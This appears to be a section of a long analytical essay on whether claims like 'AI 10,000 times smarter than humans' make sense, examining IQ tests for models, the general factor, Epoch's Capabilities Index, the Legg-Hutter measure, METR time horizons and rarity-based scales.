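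### Whether the test measures the same thing in a model

IQ tests include missing-shape puzzles because people who are good at them also tend to be good at many other things. Abilities may or may not go together in the same way in machines. To compare two groups fairly, a test needs what psychologists call *measurement invariance*, which means that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to.

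We can look for failures of this kind in the pattern of right and wrong answers. On a test that gets steadily harder, a person who solves the thirtieth puzzle has almost always solved the fifth. If a model solves the thirtieth and misses the fifth, its total score may equal a person's without indicating the same ability.

Human tests can go wrong in this way. In 2023 Tom Sühr and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires and found that the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. People rarely do that, so a model's total score can't mean what a person's does. In 2025 Sühr and colleagues extended the argument to intelligence tests, which designers calibrate on a particular human population. They argued that it is a mistake to use these tests on models without first checking what the tests measure in models.

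The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They allow that the skills IQ tests measure may go along with a wider set of abilities in people, but this would be a fact about humans, not about intelligence in general. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make, so an AI's high IQ score can't justify assumptions about its other abilities.

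Recent tests bear out their expectation of strange errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Chance would produce much of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. Still, we would not expect a person with an IQ of 151 to have trouble counting coffee mugs. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved seeing, even though the best models have mastered the Norwegian test, which consists of pictures.

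High scores also haven't guaranteed good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the direct successors of the two models that scored 151. None met the standard that the organization sets for its employees. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because plenty of people with very high IQs would also fail at a particular job.

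An IQ score can also underrate a model. About 2.7 million people alive today should be able to score 151, but none of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Claude and Levent Alpöge did.

One response is to design a test for people and machines alike. *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (Liu and Shi, 2015) tested 50 search engines and 150 people on 15 kinds of question, from arithmetic to making up a story, and 20 psychologists were asked how much each kind should count. Six-year-olds scored 55.5 and Google 26.5, a ratio of 2.1. But Google scored zero on five skills, including storytelling and spotting rules, to which the psychologists had given 60% of the weight. If all 15 kinds of question counted equally, the children would score 63 and Google 45, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. A common test avoids borrowing human norms, but somebody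 still has to choose the weights, and the ratio depends on them.

### IQ scores as a rough signal

The best defense of giving IQ tests to models is that the tests can be useful without measuring general intelligence. A test that ranks models by one skill under the same conditions can show whether they are improving. The offline test has done this reasonably well. In 2025 o3 scored 116 on it, and by the summer of 2026 the leading models scored 130 and 136. Models also got much better at programming, mathematics and the ARC puzzles over the same period, so it was correct to read the rising scores as a sign of general progress.

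The offline scores also support one narrow comparison with people. When a model outscores 99% of people on puzzles that its developers had no chance to train it on, we can fairly conclude that it is very good at solving unfamiliar puzzles of that kind. A few years ago, many skeptics doubted that language models would ever be. An IQ score also gives readers who have never heard of any AI benchmark a rough idea of how a model compares with people on such puzzles.

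This defense works only while scores can still rise. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 151 on the Norwegian test, which is the maximum, so the test can't show which of them is better at its puzzles, and the machine that Son predicted in 2017 would get the same score.

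## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

An IQ test, like any other overall measure of intelligence, turns answers to many questions into one number. Calling a machine "10,000 times smarter" than a human makes sense only if there is such a number to multiply. If people and machines have many separate abilities, and there is no single correct way to combine them, better tests won't produce a uniquely correct number.

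### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the view they oppose the *linear model*. It holds that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence rely on this model, because a graph of that growth needs intelligence on its vertical axis. The argument against it has four premises:

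1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. An overall score therefore has to sort goals and environments into types and give each type a weight.
4. No way of sorting and weighting them is privileged. For any formula, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

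Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any single score is arbitrary. The fourth premise of their argument is the most open to question. We could weight tasks by how much they matter to people, but they object that this favors what our own species is good at, just as a dolphin would give a lot of weight to echolocation.

Take two invented systems. A scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in diplomacy, and B scores 30 and 60.

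| Weight on mathematics | Weight on diplomacy | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 74 | 36 | A is ahead by a factor of 2.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 45 | A is ahead by a factor of 1.1 |
| 20% | 80% | 26 | 54 | B is ahead by a factor of 2.1 |

A and B change places when the weight on mathematics falls below about 45%, although neither has changed.

The problem remains even if every ability has a true zero. Suppose a machine is 10,000 times as good as a person at one task and half as good at another. The average of the two ratios is about 5,000. But if we measure the person against the machine, the ratios are 1/10,000 and 2, which average slightly more than 1, so the person comes out ahead. The geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, avoids this contradiction and puts the machine 71 times ahead. But the result still depends on how much weight each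 task gets. If the first task gets only 1% of the weight, the machine comes out about half as good as the person.

### The general factor in people

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that abilities tend to correlate. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains this. Researchers measure how strongly scores correlate by finding their *first principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

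When scores correlate, the choice of weights matters much less. Suppose we have 20 tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. If we split them into two sets of ten and add up each set, the two totals correlate at

(10 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.91,

even though they have no test in common. Real tests do at least as well. Krakauer cites a 2004 study in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95. So for people taking mental tests, the fourth premise is mostly false, because plausible formulas give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that these tests leave out much of what intelligence does, such as making sense of a cluttered room or responding to someone's emotions.

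It is much less clear that *g* is a single thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations can arise without any general ability. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test drew on 50 of them at random, two tests would share about 25, so their scores would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A general factor would appear in the data, but it would reflect only the overlap between tests. According to another theory, abilities help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn history. On either account, *g* is a useful summary of a person's abilities but does not cause them.

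Whatever causes it, the general factor can't tell us how many times smarter one person or machine is than another. Researchers calculate it from correlations, which stay the same if we add 1,000 points to everyone's score on one of the tests, so the calculation discards any information about where zero lies. Krakauer rescales the general factor for 19 AI models so that the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. GPT-3.5 gets 14 and GPT-4 gets 58. If we read these scores as ratios, GPT-4 would be about four times as intelligent as GPT-3.5 and infinitely more intelligent than Llama 2.

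### The general factor in AI models

AI models' scores on *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare them, are also positively correlated. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. Krakauer reports that an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac attributed about 66% of the variation in scores to one factor. In Krakauer's own sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounts for 90% of the variation.

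Part of this correlation comes from progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so a sample that covers many years will show high correlations even if models released in the same month have different strengths. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, which suggests that progress isn't the whole explanation.

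Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 on. The second group contained four models, so Krakauer rightly treats this as provisional. Once the general factor is removed, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer reads this as a sign of underlying specialized abilities. But the method by itself produces an average correlation of around −0.25, because removing a nearly equal-weighted average from five sets of scores forces what remains to sum to about zero. Only the differences between the pairs' correlations can be evidence of specialization.

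Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component captures about half the variation in scores across a set of benchmarks, and offers two explanations for why it is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but "smarter" could refer to a single ability only in the deep one.

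The post finds slight support for the contingent world in a second, smaller component. Models that scored high on it were good at working through long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefit apparently hadn't spread to mathematics. Claude has since become much stronger at mathematics, but either a general improvement or extra training in mathematics could have caused this.

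A factor that ranks models well against each other may not rank them well against people. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Skilled people from other fields got about a third right with internet access. Ordinary people can solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but GPT-4o solved fewer than one in ten. No single score could rank GPT-4o correctly against these people on both tests.

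### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, based on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

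Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

In the formula, adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves the expected scores unchanged. Benchmark results therefore can't determine the zero or the size of the unit, so the index is at best an interval scale. Epoch AI sets both by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had put them at 1 and 10,000, the index would fit the data equally well, and GPT-5 would score 10,000 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves", though a 10-point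 gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

We can get a multiple from the formula by taking the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, dividing it by the share it gets wrong, and comparing this ratio between models. GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplies the ratio by about 5 on WeirdML and about 67 on ARC-AGI. To multiply it by 10,000, a model would need a lead of about 115 points on WeirdML and 44 on ARC-AGI. The multiple has a clear meaning on each benchmark, but no single multiple describes capability in general.

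There is good evidence that the index's ranking of models is not arbitrary. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with another, built from a different set of benchmarks, for 118 model versions. The two correlate at 0.95. If the choice of benchmarks largely determined the ranking, we would expect much less agreement.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) aimed for "the simplest statistical framework possible" and introduced a method that assumes each model has a single capability. The method will always produce one number per model, so getting one is weak evidence that capability really is one quantity. The number does fit most benchmark scores well. But Epoch AI's FAQ acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and Epoch AI now also publishes separate indexes for software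 engineering and mathematics.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In 2006 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to choose the tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their fuller account, defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions. An *environment* is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, and the rewards in one environment can never add up to more than 1. The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

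Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent *π*, and the sum runs over all environments *μ*. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. For example, rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 1 in environments that take 2, 3 and 5 bits to describe add 0.8/4 + 0.4/8 + 1/32, or about 0.28, to an agent's score.

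Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well on average if simple environments count for more. The measure also gives some sensible results. For example, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

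If the weights were privileged, they would refute the fourth premise. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the machine.

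Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure. Such a machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that rewards exactly what this agent does and punishes everything else. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

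That judgment is too harsh if we can rule out contrived reference machines. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a practical test, using a simple reference machine. This was the first machine the researchers tried, and it gave sensible results. Minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. But this evidence comes from one machine, and nobody has found a rule for deciding which machines are natural.

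Even with a natural machine, the weights look odd for a measure of what people mean by "smart". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A hospital would surely take far more, so an agent's skill at running one would barely affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the measure.

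Suppose we accept the measure anyway. Unlike the general factor, it has a fixed zero, since an agent that never earned any reward would score 0. But no agent can score more than 1, so if a person scores *h*, a machine can score at most 1/*h* times as much.

| Person's score | Most that any machine could score, relative to the person |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 100 times |
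| 0.0001 | 10,000 times |

If a person scores more than a ten-thousandth of the maximum, nothing can be 10,000 times as intelligent as that person. Even a stone could score that much, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. If one of these can be described in 13 bits on the reference machine, it adds 1/8,192 to every agent's score. Leike and Hutter regard it as natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2, in which case nothing could be twice as intelligent as that agent.

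A defender of large multiples could instead compare how much reward each agent misses. If a person falls short of the maximum by 0.1 and a machine by 0.00001, the machine's shortfall is 10,000 times smaller. This ratio is meaningful for a given reference machine, but it would change with a different reference machine, and it compares how close the agents come to the maximum reward rather than how much intelligence they have.

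### Better at everything

We can sometimes rank two systems without weighting the tasks. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task on a list and better at one or more. But the ratio between their total scores can still depend on the weights. Suppose a third invented system, C, scores 95 in mathematics and 70 in diplomacy. It beats both A and B however we weight the two subjects, but its total is 1.2 times A's when mathematics has 80% of the weight and 2.9 times A's when mathematics has 20%.

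Two well-known definitions of superintelligence, both of which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, have roughly this form. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

The phrase "domains of interest" is necessary because nothing can be better at everything. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each "yes" earns the player the note, except that a "yes" in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes and dies, while a player too dim to notice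 the pattern might say no and survive. To claim that a machine is better at everything, we have to leave out tasks like this, where success depends on luck.

Dominance can also leave many systems unranked. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate AI models on 18 scales. If 18 abilities were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other on all of them would be 1 in 131,072. Positive correlations between abilities make this far more likely, so the general factor is relevant to dominance even though it can't be used to calculate how many times smarter one system is than another.

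Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will come to dominate people, and expect us to keep some advantages for as long as our minds and AI systems have different architectures. Different architectures are a good reason to expect different patterns of strengths, but they don't guarantee us any advantage, because the machine's weakest ability could still be above our strongest. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like a brain but is better than nearly everyone at every operation on its keys.

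### Chalmers on particular capacities

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to show that machines could far surpass us without assuming that intelligence is one quantity. In a 2010 essay, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers first argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. Chalmers then restated the argument using particular capacities:

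1. Some capacity, *G*, is *self-amplifying*. Increases in *G* bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have *G*.
2. Some other capacity that we care about, *H*, loosely tracks *G*.
3. So unless something gets in the way, there will be systems with far more of both than we have.

*G* might be skill at designing AI systems, and *H* might be skill at science. Neither has to be intelligence as a whole, and the argument doesn't need a formula for combining them.

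If *G* has a true zero, the argument even allows one system to have many times the *G* of another. Suppose each generation of systems designs a successor with 10% more *G*. After 97 generations, *G* will be about 10,300 times greater (1.1⁹⁷). But *H* need not grow by the same factor, because the argument requires only that *H* rise when *G* does. For example, if *G* were how efficiently AI systems use compute, *H* might rise only with the logarithm of *G*.

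METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic to help from AI, which gives the first premise some support. It is harder to predict whether the gains will remain proportionate, because the easiest improvements come first. The second premise is subject to the same uncertainty as Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds. If abilities are separate, a system could become extraordinarily good at designing AI without becoming any better at diplomacy, though it might then build another system that was better at diplomacy.

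## Measuring ability beyond the human range

We can avoid the problem of weights by looking at one ability at a time, such as programming. But once a machine passes the best people at it, nobody is left to rank it against, and it soon gets every question on a human test right. Researchers have tried other measures, such as the length of the tasks a machine can do, its cost compared with people's, and the difficulty in bits of the problems it can solve. A machine's score can double on most of these measures, but doubling means something different on each.

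### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has attracted the most attention. Fox describes how METR calculates it in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. They can also use a threshold other than 50%.

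In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Hours have a true zero, so the ratio of about 27 is meaningful, but it compares the lengths of tasks. News reports often treat it as a comparison of ability. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

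Long software tasks usually take more planning than short ones and leave more room for mistakes, so completing longer ones is good evidence of greater ability. But there is no reason to expect ability to grow in proportion to task length. We don't consider someone who can type up 27 hours of recorded interviews 27 times smarter than someone who gives up after one hour.

Suppose each model makes fatal mistakes at a steady rate. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through an hour's work, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 97.5% chance. The second model's horizon is 27 times as long, but its chance of getting through an hour's work is just under twice as high.

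The multiple also depends on the success rate used as the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and 63 minutes at 80%. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was therefore about 220 times as long as GPT-4's at 50% and about 100 times as long at 80%. If mistakes came at a steady rate, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a fourteenth, so the model must have failed some short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length.

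The tasks have changed too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test a model with a 27-hour horizon. METR has since added longer tasks, so the figures from 2025 and 2026 aren't quite comparable.

Growth in the horizon has accelerated. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is also METR's estimate from November. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often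 share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph is weak evidence for that because the tasks it measures are mostly software.

Measured by time horizon, AI has already improved 10,000-fold. METR first estimated GPT-2's horizon at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded 10,000 times that, or about five and a half hours. A 10,000-fold increase from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would give 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. A skilled person can finish a five-year project, so a model with that horizon might be no better than one expert.

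Another 10,000-fold increase from 27 hours would bring the task length to about 135 working years. No individual has ever finished a task that long, so METR would have nobody to time. The same problem has already come up with the Riemann hypothesis. People had tried and failed to prove it for 167 years, so when Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it, there was no human time to compare with theirs.

### The budget at which people become better value

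A time horizon also doesn't account for the cost of the machine's work. In July 2026 METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, which applies to problems where people and AI agents both try to improve a score. Agents tend to make more progress than people on a small budget and less on a large one. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. By March 2026 contestants had reduced the time to about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and concluded that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI agents access to the chips they needed and let them spend heavily.

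The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR repeated the measurements, their gains turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. A horizon of $3,000 is modest, since a person with that budget would be expected to gain 1.2%, or about one second. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, although it doubts that fixing this would change the horizons much. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

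An agent's quality of thought limits what more money can buy. If an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice won't necessarily double the gain. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, but a second run adds nothing because those branches are already bare. A person is slower but can reach higher.

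Doubling the expenditure horizon doesn't mean that an agent finds twice as many improvements. Suppose a person's progress is proportional to the money spent, at $2,500 for each 1%, and an agent's progress grows with the square root of its budget. Both reach 1% at $2,500, so that is the agent's horizon. An agent that makes twice the progress on every budget would match the person at $10,000, where both reach 4%, so its horizon is four times as long. An agent that makes the same progress as the first one at half the price has a horizon twice as long.

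The measure stops working once agents are better value than people at every budget, because there is then no budget at which the two are equal. METR suggests comparing the price of a 1% improvement instead. If an agent could deliver one for 25 cents, it would be 10,000 times cheaper than a person. That would be a real ratio and would matter greatly to the company paying, but cheaper chips could produce part of it without any change in the agent.

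### How few people could do it

Another way to measure ability is to ask how many people could do the same. Romero and colleagues place questions on a scale of rarity:

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly and *B* is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a ten-thousandth can answer is at level 4. A system's ability is the level of question it can handle.

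Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had to estimate *p*. They collected questions with known human results from five sources, including international school tests and a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. The test-takers were often younger or better educated than the world average, so the researchers gave language models each question, a description of the people who took it and the share who got it right, and asked what share of the world would get it right.

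To check the method, they gave the models one group's results, such as those of the younger test-takers, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the best predictions were off by an average of three percentage points, compared with about seven when the group's own results were used as the estimate. The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The groups' own results correlated at about 0.83 with everyone's, while the models' predictions correlated at only 0.5 to 0.7, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Estimating results for the whole world is harder than either of these tasks.

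The researchers also wanted to compare different abilities. They started from the scales of Zhou and colleagues, on which a language model rates from 0 to 5 how much a question demands of each ability. Each additional level was supposed to make success about ten times rarer, whatever the ability, but Romero and colleagues found that this factor, the base *B*, varies a great deal between abilities.

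| What the question demands | Base *B* | How much rarer success becomes over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much there is to get through) | about 32 | 33,000 times |
| Attention | about 17 | 4,900 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | about 6.7 | 300 times |
| Knowledge | about 5.1 | 130 times |
| Comprehension | about 1 | hardly at all |

The choice of base can change which of a system's abilities looks more impressive. Suppose a model reaches level 5 in knowledge and level 4 in attention. With a base of 10 for both, one person in 100,000 could match its knowledge and one in 10,000 could match its attention. With the separate bases, about one in 3,500 could match its knowledge and one in 84,000 could match its attention.

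Romero and colleagues adjusted the scales in this way before concluding that AI is furthest ahead of people in knowledge. That finding is more informative than a single overall score. But a base near 1 for comprehension means that people found the questions rated harder about as easy as the others, so the ratings for that ability may not measure difficulty at all.

Romero and colleagues treat *L* as a ratio scale. If it is one, doubling the level squares the rarity. With a base of 10, one person in 100 succeeds at level 2, one in 10,000 at level 4, and one in 100 million at level 8. The median person can handle questions that half of people get right, so they are at about level 0.3. Someone who can do what only one person in eight billion can is at level 9.9, or 33 times the median person's level. This multiple is the same for any base, and nobody alive could exceed it.

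Level 0 on this scale is whatever everyone can do. People can all do a great deal, such as recognize objects and follow simple instructions, so level 0 doesn't mean no ability. If nobody can answer a question, *p* is zero and the question has no finite level. The scale can therefore show that a machine is beyond the human range, but not how far beyond.

### Testing a claim to a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues make the bolder claim that levels on their scales can be compared as ratios, as lengths and weights can. Zero means that a task places no demand on an ability, and a task at level 6 is meant to demand twice as much as one at level 3. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. They put the largest Llama 3.1 model at 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, for example. Abilities could therefore be compared as ratios too.

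Their definitions differ on where zero is. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can do a task at level *l*, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6. In powers of ten, the rarity rises from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5 rather than 2. They also define level *l* as the highest at which 95% of groups of 10^*l* people would contain somebody who succeeds. That means about one person in 330 at level 3 and one in 330,000 at level 6, a factor of 2.2. Rarity measured in powers of ten exactly doubles from level 3 to level 6 only if everybody succeeds at level 0 and success becomes ten times rarer with each level.

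Zhou and colleagues offer a second interpretation based on *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this interpretation, doubling the demand halves the log-odds. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of tasks at demand level 3. Halving the log-odds gives 67% at level 6, and halving them again gives 59% at level 12. The success rate approaches 50% but never reaches it, even though Zhou and colleagues define ability as the level where the success rate is 50%. The curves they fit to models' results do pass through 50%, so they can't follow the halving rule.

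Under a different rule, each doubling of the demand could divide the odds themselves by a fixed number. The success rate could then fall below 50%, and "twice the demand" would have a consistent meaning. But, as with Thurstone's scale, the logarithms of the levels would fit the same results equally well, with equal steps instead of equal ratios.

The ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, chosen by matching each task to a written description. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions only show an order, but say they chose how quickly the levels rise to make them comparable across abilities. The bases that Romero and colleagues later measured range from about 1 to 32, which suggests that the levels are not comparable.

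The ratings are still useful. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people, and ratings of 16,108 questions helped predict which new questions a model would get right, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a job needs such predictions more than ratios. The ratings also don't change when a stronger model comes out, unlike scores that depend on comparing models with each other.

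### Extending the differences between people

Ryan Greenblatt tries to describe machines beyond the human range by extrapolating from the differences between people. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, which he calls speculative, he guesses that once a company's AIs match top experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute would let it run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. The AIs' quality would also improve by the equivalent of a 20-fold climb in rank within a profession, such as from 2,000th best to 100th best. For an AI that is already the best, he asks how many Earths it would take to produce a person as good.

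He also offers a second version, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of professional skill instead of multiplying rank by 20. The number of copies and their speed stay the same.

Greenblatt applies these rates to a millionfold increase, his median guess for the first year after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases, so the number of copies is multiplied by 3⁶, or 729, and their speed by 1.25⁶, or about 3.8. From his starting point of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, the company would reach about 15 million copies at 190 times human speed, doing the work of 2.8 billion people. Greenblatt rounds up at each step and gets four billion.

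The two versions differ greatly on quality. In most research fields, Greenblatt starts the AI about one standard deviation (SD) below the best person. In a field of two million people, the best person is about five SDs above the median, so the AI would start about four SDs above the median, in about 63rd place.

| Effective compute multiplied by | Rank version: as rare as one person in | SDs above the median | SD version: as rare as one person in |
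|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 630,000 | 5.2 | 10 million |
| 100 | 13 million | 6.4 | 13 billion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 8.8 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 million | 2 trillion | 11.2 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

After a millionfold increase, the rank version gives an AI as good as the best person from a million Earths, and the SD version gives one as good as the best person from about 2 × 10²² Earths. The results differ because each tenfold increase makes the AI exactly 20 times rarer in the rank version, while on a normal curve each further SD increases rarity by a larger factor than the last. Moving from the median to 1.2 SDs above it makes a person about four times rarer. Moving from 4 to 5.2 SDs makes the AI about 300 times rarer, and moving from 10 to 11.2 makes it about 370,000 times rarer.

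Greenblatt thinks the rank version may be better near the top of the human range, where AI has improved more slowly than the SD version would predict. Beyond that range he prefers SDs, and his best argument is Go. He estimates that the best Go program that could be built today would have 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute of the first program to beat the best human. He expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could compete. The rank version predicts too little progress to account for such a large lead.

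But the figure of 1.2 SDs is uncertain. Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SDs higher on an American college entrance exam, 1.2 higher on the law school exam and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. He also used human brain size, where a brain 12% larger is one SD above average and goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps, which would add 6 SDs of IQ if the relationship held that far. After allowing for other ways of relating brain size to training compute, he gets between 2 and 6 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Six such increases would add 3 SDs in total at 0.5 SDs each, or 36 at 6 SDs each.

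Greenblatt estimates that human ability probably reaches its limit 7 to 9 standard deviations (SDs) above the median. An AI at 11.2 SDs would then be more able than any possible human, and the figure "one person in 5 × 10²⁸" comes from extending the normal distribution further than any real population would fit it. Such an AI also wouldn't be 2.8 times as skilled as one at 4 SDs, because the SD scale has no true zero.

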